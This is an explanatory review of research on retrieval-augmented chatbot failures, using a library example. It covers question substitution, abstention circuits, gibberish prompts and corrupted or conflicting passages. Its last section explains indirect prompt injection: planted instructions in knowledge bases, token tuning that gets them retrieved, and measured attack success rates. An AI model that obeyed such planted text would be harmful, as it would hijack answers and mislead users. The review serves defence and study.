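*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a model answers a question it could recognise as defective, it is answering a different question. In this account, the model first turns the user's question q into its own interpretation q*, and then answers q*. If the patron asks how to get back a deposit that doesn't exist, the model may in effect answer "How do I return a DVD?", and its answer to that question can be entirely correct.

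In one test question, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to answer which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b behaved as though it had been asked which of them was more likely to be uncomfortable, which invites a stereotype.

To detect such substitutions, Gourabathina and colleagues have the model write out its reasoning. A model then reads only this reasoning and reconstructs the question it seems to address. A vote among three automatic comparisons determines whether the reconstruction matches the original question, and the model should abstain if it doesn't. The researchers tested the method with four models on nine datasets, measuring how often it chose correctly between answering and abstaining. It beat five other methods in 33 of the 36 model-dataset pairs, and its average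 improvement over the best competitor across all 36 was 8.7%.

The other methods did worse on datasets with unanswerable questions than on those without, by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points depending on the subject. For the new method, the gaps were 3 to 7 points. This fits the idea that models misread unanswerable questions in particular.

The evidence is indirect, however. A detector can work for reasons other than the theory behind it. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Muddled reasoning might also lead to a bad reconstruction even if the model understood the question. None of the experiments involved retrieval. In a RAG chatbot, the retrieved passages might well encourage the substitution, because they can answer a different question from the one the patron asked.

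### A signal to abstain that comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, give an explanation based on the model's internal workings. They look at the moment before the first word of the reply, when the model has given a score to every token that could come next. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and the researchers treat all others as the start of an answer. They define the margin

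Δ(x) = z_answer(x) − z_abstain(x)

where z_answer is the highest score among the tokens that begin an answer to question x, and z_abstain is the highest among those that begin an abstention. If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. This matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The researchers measured Δ in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One dataset had questions with no definitive answer, and the other two supplied text that sometimes lacked the answer, much as a failed search would. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, Δ was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer, but Δ was still zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

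Because a model adds up the outputs of its components, Δ can be split into their separate contributions:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ v_k(x)

Here v_k is component k's push towards answering (if positive) or abstaining (if negative), and κ collects a few remaining terms. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, once while pressing all the gates open and once while pressing them closed. The components whose gates resisted this pressure were the ones that mattered for the decision, and they made up 5.2% of the total in the median model. Those that pushed towards answering were mostly in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the accumulated push towards answering.

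Moderately boosting the components linked to abstaining cut wrongly attempted answers from 30% to 20% but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. An extreme boost to the components linked to answering almost eliminated needless abstentions, but no boost to those linked to abstaining eliminated wrongly attempted answers.

The components that favour answering evidently also help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, so the picture of two opposing teams is somewhat too simple. When the researchers removed these components, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse, and Δ became much worse at distinguishing the questions. The 81% is an average over many questions, so it doesn't prove that a signal to abstain was present every time the model answered wrongly.

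The two explanations can both be true. A model might replace the patron's question with an easier one early on, and a late signal of doubt might then fail to stop the answer. But the explanations differ on the cases where the model fails, because if it has fully replaced the question with an answerable one, there is little reason to expect a signal to abstain. Neither group tested its explanation against the other's.

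### Irrelevant and gibberish instructions

Meaningless text can also affect a model when the question is sound. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) put text unrelated to the task in the system prompt, which normally holds the operator's instructions. They used an automatic search to generate many such prompts and keep those that most shifted the model's answers in a chosen direction. One version was mostly digits, punctuation and unpronounceable letter groups, with enough English to specify the form of the answer.

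On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Qwen3.5-27B got 41% right with the best of seven standard prompts, 54% with readable but irrelevant ones and 55% with gibberish. The scores are consistent with a test of only 90 questions, so the gain would be about 13 questions. Three smaller models showed no clear benefit. With gibberish, two scored below their best standard prompt, and the third scored about one percentage point above it, well within the variation between runs.

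Gibberish was less effective at forcing a specific behaviour. It made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 57% of the time, while readable but irrelevant prompts did so almost every time. Batorski and colleagues conclude that steering a model to a precise output requires coherent language.

Unlike the gibberish in the experiments, characters that a patron types by accident arrive in the user's message, and no search has selected them for their effect on the model. The experiments also didn't use retrieval, so they don't show how gibberish affects a RAG chatbot. But they give operators a reason to remove stray characters and leftover text from the system prompt, because a model may respond to material that a human reader would skip.

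## What happens when retrieved passages are irrelevant, false or contradictory?

Even when a question is clear, the retrieved passages can lack the answer or contain a wrong one. If a passage is off-topic or incomplete, like the notice about the film evening, the model must abstain, use its parametric knowledge or guess. The model may also repeat errors from an outdated or false passage, such as the old leaflet.

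The effect also depends on what the passage contradicts. If the retriever returns both the leaflet and the current rule, the two passages conflict, and the model can compare their dates if they have any. If it returns only the leaflet, the leaflet can conflict only with the model's parametric knowledge. That knowledge probably doesn't include this library's rules, so the model has little basis for rejecting the figure of 7 days.

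Retrieved passages can be misleading because they were written as jokes or satire. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, a feature that puts a generated summary above the search results, advised mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice matched a joke posted on the forum Reddit eleven years earlier. In *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024), Liz Reid, Google's head of search, acknowledged that some summaries had drawn on sarcastic forum posts. She also discussed a summary about how many rocks to eat, which relied on a satirical article. Few serious pages address that question, so the search had little else to retrieve.

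### One knowledge base with four kinds of damage

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested both kinds of harm with the same questions. They took 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic subjects, and turned each into a short reference article that gives the correct option. A language model, Claude 3 Haiku, then wrote twelve damaged versions of every article, applying four kinds of damage at subtle, moderate and obvious levels:

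- Factual corruption replaces the correct option with a plausible wrong one.
- Contradiction adds a statement that a different option is correct.
- A numeric typo changes a figure, for example by dropping a digit, but the article still names the correct option.
- Relevance poisoning adds off-topic filler.

All 182,546 documents went into one knowledge base. For each condition, a filter restricted the search to one kind and level of damage, while the retriever, the questions and the prompt stayed the same. Five models gave 52,500 answers in total, each answering 700 of the questions under 15 conditions: the twelve kinds of damaged document, clean documents only, no retrieval, and a search without any filter. In every condition with a search, the model read the top five documents, and the prompt didn't warn that they might be wrong.

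The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The four rows for damaged documents are averages over the three severities.

| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Off-topic filler | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
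| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Clean and damaged, unfiltered | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Clean documents raised every model's score to between 98.6% and 100%, so a test that used only clean documents would have shown almost no difference among the five. With factually corrupted documents, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near 75%, Qwen3-32B fell to about 30%, and Llama 3.1 8B did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

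Yang and colleagues measure the impact of damage of type t and severity s on a model M as

Δ(M, t, s) = Acc(M, clean) − Acc(M, t, s)

where Acc is accuracy. Averaged over the severities, factual corruption cost Qwen3-32B 70 points and Opus 25, although Qwen had known more of the answers without retrieval. Five models are too few to establish how the two abilities relate in general. But this pair is enough to show that an operator can't pick a robust model by how much it knows.

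The severity of the damage mattered much less than the kind. For factual corruption, a model's scores at the three severity levels never differed by more than 3 points. Moderate contradictions harmed four of the five models more than subtle or obvious ones did. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41% with moderate contradictions and about 56% with subtle or obvious ones. However, no human checked the severity labels, so this pattern may reflect how Claude 3 Haiku writes a "moderate" contradiction.

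### What the experiment leaves out

The clean scores are very high partly because the documents come from the test itself, and each one names the correct option for the model to copy. The multiple-choice format also shows the model the right answer, which can help it reject a false document, whereas a patron asking about DVD loans doesn't supply answer options. Yang and colleagues recommend using the results to compare models and kinds of damage, not to predict how often a real chatbot will fail.

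One generator produced all the damage, and two of the five models are from the same Claude family. Those two may be better or worse than other models at recognising its errors. MMLU questions have probably also appeared in training data, which would inflate the scores measured without retrieval.

The main text of *RAGSTRESS* describes the off-topic filler condition as replacing a document's content with filler, but the appendix describes adding two or three sentences of filler and keeping the right answer. The scores fit the appendix, since Llama 3.1 8B knew only 42% of the answers and could hardly have answered 94% of the questions from filler alone. The experiment therefore shows that a little filler beside the answer does little harm, but not what happens when the answer is missing.

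The contradiction condition has a similar problem. According to the main text, the damaged document gives a wrong answer that contradicts the model's knowledge. According to the appendix, the document gives the right answer and then the wrong one. Neither version resembles two sources that disagree, such as the library's leaflet and its current rule, which may have different dates and authors that a model could compare.

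### Why mixed passages do less harm than uniformly bad ones

Without the filter, damaged documents outnumbered clean ones by twelve to one and made up about 79% of what the retriever returned. All five models still scored far higher than they did with factual corruption alone. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 82% rather than 30%.

Yang and colleagues explain that models can partly recover when clean evidence is still available. On average, about one of the five retrieved documents was clean. The other four were damaged, but probably less harmful than that sounds, because typos and filler leave the correct option in place. If the retriever returned the four kinds of damage equally often, a typical set would contain one clean document, two with a typo or filler, one that contradicts itself and one that gives only a wrong answer. In the filtered condition, the model saw no document that supported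 the right answer.

A mixed knowledge base can still be worse than none. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82% with the unfiltered search and 87% without any documents.

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, gave a small version of Llama 3.1 8B three passages to read before each answer. A program altered names and numbers or inserted negations in one, two or all three of them. Among questions that the model had answered correctly from clean passages, it failed on 36% when one passage was altered, 54% when two were and 72% when all three were. The last figure is rough, with a confidence interval of 52% to 92%, because there were only 37 distinct questions.

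Many of those losses were refusals. The altered detail appeared in 11% of all answers with one bad passage, 24% with two and 15% with three. With three, the model declined to answer 63% of the time. But a refusal can still pass on the error, since more than half of the answers that repeated a false detail also said that the information was insufficient.

Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, tested older models in conditions closer to the library's, where a false passage appears beside true ones. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from five retrieved passages and added one passage that supported a different answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini kept the correct answer in 75% of cases, switched to the false one in 16%, and gave another response in the rest.

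### When a passage conflicts with what the model knows

A model that can answer a question from memory might resist a false passage, but the prompt can prevent it from using that memory. Fasolino also tested the same model without passages and with three true but off-topic ones. It answered 84% of the questions correctly from memory and 78% with clean retrieved passages. With off-topic passages it answered none, and replied every time that it lacked information. The prompt for both retrieval tests told the model to answer only from the passages, and it followed that instruction even when it could evidently have answered from memory. The false passages in his main experiment therefore didn't have to override the model's memory, because the prompt had already excluded answers from memory.

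Earlier studies disagreed about whether models follow a retrieved passage or their own memory when the two conflict. According to the review in *RAGSTRESS*, Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models relied too much on memory when a passage replaced one name with another, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the outcome depended on how the conflict was framed. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) introduced conflicts of graded strength between passages and memory. Yang and colleagues consider it the closest forerunner of their severity levels.

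The type of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a summary of a keynote lecture, reports that supplied text is less likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed. These two properties predicted this effect better than how well known the fact was. This is awkward for RAG, because changing facts are one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

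Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to using both its own knowledge and the retrieved documents well. Clean documents raised its score by 21 points over its score without retrieval, and factual corruption lowered it by only 4. Yang and colleagues did not investigate why Opus differs from Qwen3-32B. The advantage also depends on knowing the subject. MMLU covers textbook material, but even a discerning model has no knowledge of a private loan rule to check the leaflet against.

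### Does irrelevant text help or hurt?

The finding that filler does little harm seems to contradict one of the best-known results on this subject. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that irrelevant statements caused models to make mistakes on arithmetic problems. *The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that random documents could improve the answers of a RAG system. Adding them to four retrieved documents raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points, a relative gain of 35%, which implies an increase from about 20% to 27%.

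The benefit was real in those experiments but seems to have come largely from their settings. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) first reproduced the benefit with the original models, Llama 2 and MPT. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens and offered a code for "no answer", and the software cut off every response after 15 tokens. The software also gave the models the text without the chat format that some of them had learned in training.

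When Mazuryk and colleagues relaxed these restrictions, accuracy without random documents improved. The benefit of adding random documents disappeared for several newer models and became much weaker for Llama 3. Many of the errors under the restrictions had been truncated or malformed answers, so the random text had probably affected how the models worded their replies more than their ability to find the answer.

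Even *The Power of Noise* found that passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer reduced accuracy. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark for understanding documents mixed with distractors, notes that the harm from noise depends on how it relates to the question. For the DVD question, a passage about the loan period for CDs is more harmful than one about the history of Peru, because the model could mistake the CD figure for the answer.

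Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this danger into a number. They gave a model a question q and one irrelevant passage p, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to do so:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A passage also scores high when the model ignores it and answers from memory, so the researchers use the score only to compare passages for the same question. Passages with higher scores harmed the model's answers more when the prompt also included a passage with the correct answer.

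The irrelevant passages that the retriever ranked highest were also the most distracting, and adding a reranker made the top-ranked ones even more distracting. A reranker improves the selection overall, but an irrelevant passage that it ranks highly tends to look very much like an answer.

In 2024, Park and Lee took questions that a model had answered correctly from the top five retrieved passages and added either a random passage or the one ranked sixth. On the Natural Questions dataset, the sixth-ranked passage overturned more correct answers than the random one for five of seven models. In another case, a model asked to name the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics answered Yuval Katzenelson instead of Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. A retrieved passage had described Katzenelson, an Israeli teenager, as the "first prize winner" in 2012.

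Software can filter out unrelated passages more easily than plausible but false ones. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes tests in which a model judged each document before answering. Passages that belonged to other questions were easy to separate from the evidence, while passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer were harder.

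### How unrelated text weakens the right answer

Even completely unrelated text can do some harm. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens inside five small open models. They gave the models the words "The capital of Germany is" and measured the score for "Berlin" as the next token. Adding the unrelated sentence "Computers are useful" lowered that score by 1.1. If the other scores had stayed the same, this would have cut the odds of "Berlin" against any rival token to a third of what they were. A false statement that the capital is Munich lowered the score by 2.6, while a true statement about the capital of France raised it by 1.8, presumably because it gave an example of the kind of answer required.

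The researchers traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. These heads drew on the question when the prompt contained nothing else, but when unrelated text came first, some of their attention moved to that text and they contributed less to the right answer. The loss came mainly from this weaker use of the question, and the unrelated text did little to suppress the answer directly.

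Blocking about ten of these heads (roughly 1% of a model's heads) from attending to the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and preserved most of the benefit of helpful passages. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments used versions without chat training, so current chatbots may depend on other components.

### Noise and missing answers in company documents

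Most of these experiments use encyclopedia passages and short questions. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 983 test cases built from 491 real queries in the logs of Chinese company systems, in areas such as medicine, law and energy. In 447 cases, the retrieved documents included related but unhelpful material. In 227, they lacked the necessary information, and in 309 they contradicted each other. It tested thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

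With noisy documents, the retrieved text supported 64% to 77% of the claims in the responses, depending on the model. The test did not include the same queries with clean documents, so these figures don't show how much of the shortfall the noise caused. The prompts were also demanding, with an average of about eight instructions on format, style and the handling of evidence.

The results for missing information are clearer. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best record, correctly declining to answer in 43% of these cases, while one Qwen3 model did so in only 7%. Fasolino's much smaller model declined every time, but his passages were unrelated to the question, and his prompt required a refusal whenever they lacked the answer. The *EnterpriseRAG* documents covered the right topic but lacked the answer, and not every prompt explained what to do when information was missing. A passage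 about DVD loans that omits the loan period is probably more likely to lead a model to make up a figure than a notice about a film evening is.

### Five relationships between sources

Two passages can give different answers without either being wrong. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that the right response depends on why the sources differ. They ran 458 queries, most through Google Search, and got about nine sources for each. Trained annotators read the sources and sorted the queries into five categories.

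| Relationship between the sources | Example query | Expected response | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without expressing doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
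| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the newest figure, and mention older ones if useful | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of the series *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source | 5 |

The library needs at least two of these responses. Separate DVD loan periods for individuals and schools are complementary, so the chatbot should give both. The leaflet's 7-day period is outdated, so the chatbot should give only the current 14 days or say clearly that the 7-day period no longer applies. If it answers "7 or 14 days, depending on the source", it quotes its sources accurately but doesn't tell the patron which period applies.

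Cattan and colleagues found this kind of failure often. With a plain prompt, the models' responses included the correct answer in 87% to 92% of cases that had one. But across all queries, only 59% to 68% of responses handled the sources the way the category required. An LLM judge made these assessments and agreed with human judgments in 89 of 100 checked cases.

The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, responded appropriately to 36% of the queries with conflicting opinions and to at least 74% in the other categories. When it failed on contested questions, it tended to present a single view or favour one strongly. When the sources agreed, or differed only because some were old, models often hedged unnecessarily.

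Giving the models the correct category raised the share of appropriate responses by 24 percentage points on average. They could evidently write the right kind of answer when given the category. Identifying it themselves was harder, and the best model did so correctly for 65% of the queries.

Five cases of misinformation are too few to show how models deal with false pages. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most such pages out of the top ten results, but an organisation's own search may have no such protection. The researchers also chose queries likely to produce disagreement, so the counts don't show how often each kind of disagreement occurs in ordinary use.

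The tests themselves can contain outdated information. In an example from Park and Lee, one passage listed 14 members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, as of May 2017, and another listed 15 as of June 2018. The model answered 15, but the answer key had 14, so the test counted the newer figure as an error.

### What sways a model when passages disagree

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tests whether models consider how many independent sources support each side of a question, as a person weighing conflicting sources might. It introduces GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions with 15,058 web documents, about half on each side. The models received the text of each document without its source or date.

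Repetition had the clearest effect. For 200 questions, Naphade gave four models documents that all opposed their initial answer. Depending on the model, the answer changed in 63% to 68% of cases when the documents were all different, and in 70% to 77% when they were reworded copies of a single document.

When different documents did reverse an answer, it took only 1.3 to 1.5 of them on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 reworded copies. A second independent source therefore had more effect than a second copy, but further copies kept changing answers. GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side for the average question, while a program can produce any number of copies. If the sets of copies were larger than the sets of different documents, that explains some of the copies' advantage.

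The models were also given nothing to show that the copies shared one origin. A real chatbot often has file names or addresses that could reveal this, if its operator includes them in the context. If five library branches each reworded the old leaflet for their own web page, the retriever might return five passages with "7 days" and none with the current rule. Removing near-duplicates before the search would leave room for the right passage.

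The order of the documents had a smaller effect. Naphade gave the models one document that agreed with their initial answer and one that disagreed, and changed which came first. The models were more likely to keep that answer when the document that agreed came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 3.5%.

When the models started with one document on each side, they needed more additional evidence to change their answers. Reworded copies lost some of their influence. They had less influence than different documents on Llama 3.1 70B, but sometimes still had more on smaller models.

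Naphade also concludes that larger models respond less to evidence. The support for this is weak. The study defines a model's responsiveness as the average size of the change in its probability of answering "yes":

PL = (1/n) · Σ | P(yes | question, documents) − P(yes | question) |

It reports 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.075 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These values are almost the same as the changes in the two models' average probabilities, in which moves towards "yes" and "no" cancel out. A curve that Naphade fitted to ten models slopes gently downwards with size and predicts about 0.12 for a 70-billion-parameter model, sixteen times the figure reported for Llama.

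The study doesn't establish whether models prefer good evidence to bad. Naphade had a model label documents as strong, medium or weak according to their citations and expert testimony, but left these labels out of the experiments as too subjective. Repetition might affect a model's answers even if the model gives more weight to well-supported documents.

Operators also cannot reliably find out which passage a model relied on by asking it. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model was right for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine documents.

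### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

When Naphade had the models assess the documents for contradictions, they detected about 90% of them. Models did much worse in *EnterpriseRAG*, where they had to answer a user's query. DeepSeek R1 pointed out the contradiction in 44% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 18.5%. Miao and colleagues gave credit only when the response explicitly described the conflict, so these figures may exclude cases where a model detected the conflict but presented only one side.

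Comparing results across prompts gives some support to this explanation. Some prompts contained a rule for handling contradictory evidence or similar problems, and all 13 models recognised conflicts more often with such a rule. For missing information, the rules made a statistically significant difference in only two models. Miao and colleagues suggest that a model can see a contradiction in the text once it is told to look for one, but to notice a gap, it has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

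The researchers did not assign the rules at random, so the prompts with rules may also have differed from the others in other ways. They constructed 91% of the contradictions artificially, although models recognised the 27 natural ones at a similar rate. An operator can easily add and test an instruction to report disagreements between documents. With the library's two loan rules, this instruction could lead the chatbot to mention both figures, so the patron would at least know to ask which one is current.

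## How can text in a retrieved document act as an instruction?

In June 2024 a developer showed a chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of LLM, a program for running language models. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil and mentioned its favourite snacks. Simon Willison (2024), in *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, traced the persona to the program's release notes, which he had written himself. The notes explained how to continue an earlier conversation, with an example in which a user asked a model to play a gerbil and the model replied as one.

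The documentation contained nothing about the meaning of life, and the nearest passages the vector search found were apparently the gerbil's thoughts on snacks. The system combined them with the question in a single prompt, and the model answered as the gerbil.

Willison had written the example for people learning to use the program, and the user's question was harmless, so nobody intended an attack. He still calls it an accidental indirect prompt injection, which is right if the term describes a text's effect on a model, regardless of the writer's intent. The chatbot adopted a persona nobody had asked for, but the retrieved section included the gerbil's replies as well as the request, so the model may have imitated a sample conversation more than it followed an instruction.

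### Why a model acts on text it was only meant to read

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it on requests paired with good responses, so it learns to find a request in its input and carry it out. They can also teach it to prioritize the operator's instructions over text from a web page, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the token sequence enforces.

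Training models to follow instructions may be part of the reason they obey instructions in retrieved documents. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in knowledge bases and found that models with this training were generally more vulnerable than base models without it.

A rule that the model must ignore every instruction in a passage would not work well. "Return DVDs to the ground-floor desk" is an instruction to patrons, and the library's chatbot should pass it on. A line in the staff handbook that tells employees to send loan questions to the front desk has the same grammar, but the chatbot should not act on it. The two instructions differ in who is addressing whom, which is often unclear from a short passage. Sometimes a user wants the model to follow instructions in a document, such as the printed notes on a form it is filling in.

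### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

SQL is a language for sending commands to databases. Suppose the library's catalogue builds each search command by pasting in the visitor's text with an apostrophe on each side. SQL uses apostrophes as quotation marks, so if the text itself contains one, the search term ends early and the database reads the rest as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this, and a search for the author O'Brien can break the command by accident.

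Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank for the search term, and the database works out the command's structure before filling in the blank. The term can then contain anything without changing the command.

Prompt injection has a similar origin to SQL injection, since the chatbot also joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string. A database query can hold untrusted text in a placeholder, which the database treats only as data. Language models have no equivalent, which is why David C of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the two problems as the same.

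A database can treat a search term as inert, but a retrieved passage has to influence the chatbot's answer or there would be no point in retrieving it. The library wants the passage to determine which loan period the chatbot gives, but not whether it answers or which website it recommends. No formal grammar marks that boundary, so the chatbot's operator can only measure how often the model resists injected instructions, whereas a programmer can show that a parameterised query prevents injection into a database.

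### From the first warnings to tests of whole systems

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described how indirect prompt injection can compromise real applications. Until then, the usual attacker was a user who typed hostile text into a model. The paper turned attention to people who plant such text where a system will later retrieve it, so that the harm falls on other users.

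Many later experiments tested only the second half of this process, which is what a model does with an instruction once it has been retrieved. According to Chang and colleagues, researchers usually arranged for the model to see the planted text. In some tests the user asked about the latest email, which was the hostile one, and in others the knowledge base contained only one hostile document. These experiments don't show whether an ordinary question would retrieve the planted text.

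EchoLeak, a widely cited case from 2025, is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could extract a company's data without any action by the recipient. Chang and colleagues cite it as a real incident, as does *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026), but neither work names anyone who lost data.

### Five stages before an instruction changes an answer

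The table follows the invented patron's comment from the library's website to a later patron who asks about DVDs.

| Stage | What has to happen | What might stop the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The text gets into the knowledge base | Staff leave website comments out |
| Retrieval | The text ranks near the top for someone's question | Official passages match the question better |
| Selection | The instruction survives splitting, reranking and the final cut | The splitter separates the instruction from the words about DVDs |
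| Obedience | The model acts on the instruction | The model treats it as one patron's remark |
| Effect | The reply or action changes in a way that matters | The reply is so odd that the patron asks a librarian |

An attack has to pass all five, so its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(entry) · P(retrieval) · P(selection) · P(obedience) · P(effect)

Each factor is the probability that the attack passes that stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. If entry is certain and the attack passes each of the other stages 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 41% of cases. A test that places the instruction directly in the context leaves out the first three factors.

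Whether an instruction can get into a retrieved document depends mostly on who can write to the sources. Anyone can send an email or comment on a public page, and the gerbil example came from the documentation's own author.

### Plain instructions seldom reach the model

An instruction to ignore everything else and print a fixed phrase has little in common with a question about DVD loans, so their embedding vectors are far apart. In *HIJACKRAG*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this distance using 100 questions from each of three datasets. They planted five texts per question and counted an attack as successful if the model printed a fixed phrase.

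Texts with nothing to match the question never reached the top five results and never succeeded as attacks. Texts that matched the question but contained only a bare command were retrieved almost every time, yet Llama 3 8B followed the command in only 22% to 23% of cases. The full attack, which also drew the model away from the original question, succeeded in 90% to 97% of cases. Another version, tuned more closely to the retriever, ranked slightly higher but succeeded only 80% to 84% of the time. The researchers suggest that the tuning made the text less natural.

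The high success rates come from a set-up that favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five passages for each question and the system retrieved only five, so the model usually saw only planted passages. When the system retrieved ten, about half of them were still planted, and the attack success rate fell from 90–97% to 69–88% across three small models.

### One planted text among millions

Chang and colleagues let the attacker plant only one text per question. They took 100 ordinary questions from each of eleven standard search collections, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. The planted instruction never reached the top five results in any collection without added text to help it get retrieved.

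An automatic search then chose a few tokens to add to the planted text, solely to move its vector towards the question's. The search needed no access to the knowledge base or the embedding model's parameters, and it cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model. On seven of the eleven collections, adding five to ten tokens put the planted text in the top five results almost every time. The abstract's claim of near-100% retrieval across all eleven is somewhat generous, because on harder collections such as MS MARCO it took around 15 tokens to bring the rate above 80%.

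A planted text p reaches the top K passages for question q if

sim(q, p) > s_K(q)

where sim measures the closeness of two vectors, and s_K(q) is the closeness of the K-th best honest passage. Chang and colleagues call this threshold the corpus competition level. It mattered far more than the size of the collection, which showed no visible relationship with success. With K = 5 on MS MARCO, the threshold was about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded.

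The retriever returned the gerbil passage because hardly any other passages matched the question. By the same reasoning, the library's chatbot is most vulnerable on questions that its own documents barely cover. A planted comment is more likely to be retrieved for a question about Japanese DVDs, which no official passage answers, than for one about loan periods.

The attacker usually needs to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. Tokens chosen for one small Qwen model brought the planted text into the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model, though the attack transferred much better between some other pairs of models. The experiments used only vector search. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that keyword matching or a reranker might weaken the attack, and many current systems have both. The results therefore show that a cheap attack can pass the retrieval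 stage, but not how often it would in a typical system today.

### Splitting and selection

In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) tested planted documents in complete systems. These documents stated false answers but gave no instructions, so the results are better evidence of which text a system selects than of whether it obeys instructions in that text. The knowledge base held honest documents for 119 questions and 3,000 unrelated documents, and the researchers added one planted document for each question they tested. By default, the system split documents into passages of up to 1,000 characters and gave six passages to Llama 3 8B.

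Without an attack, the system answered 75% of the questions correctly. A planted document with no special tuning reduced this to 43%. The system gave only the false answer in 19% of cases and mentioned both answers in another 18.5%. Such documents supplied nearly two of the six passages on average, because a false document about the right subject already resembles the question. Retrieval was therefore a much smaller obstacle here than for the bare instructions in the other two studies.

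De Stefano and colleagues then applied four published methods for raising a document's rank. The share of false answers averaged 27% when the text that attracted the retriever and the false answer were together, but 18% when they were far apart, no higher than with untuned documents. This is probably because splitting a document puts distant parts into different passages, so the passage that ranks well may lack the false answer.

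The paper reports a typical success rate of about 40%, or up to 60% when counting answers that mention both versions. But in the default system, only the two best methods came close to 40%, at 37% and 39%. The others reached 24% and 18.5%.

Changing the system's settings gave little protection. One reranker reduced the number of false answers but roughly halved the number of correct answers when there was no attack. Having more genuine documents helped somewhat. In a comparison using only 20 questions, with six planted documents per question, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when there was one genuine document and 45% when there were four.

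### From reading an instruction to obeying it

Chang and colleagues also tested whether eleven openly available models, with up to 32 billion parameters, would obey the planted text once the retriever had returned it. A single planted text made most of them answer "Yes" to nearly every question, including one about a book series that needed a different kind of answer. Larger models were no safer. The researchers conclude that nearly any model can be hijacked reliably once the text is among the top passages.

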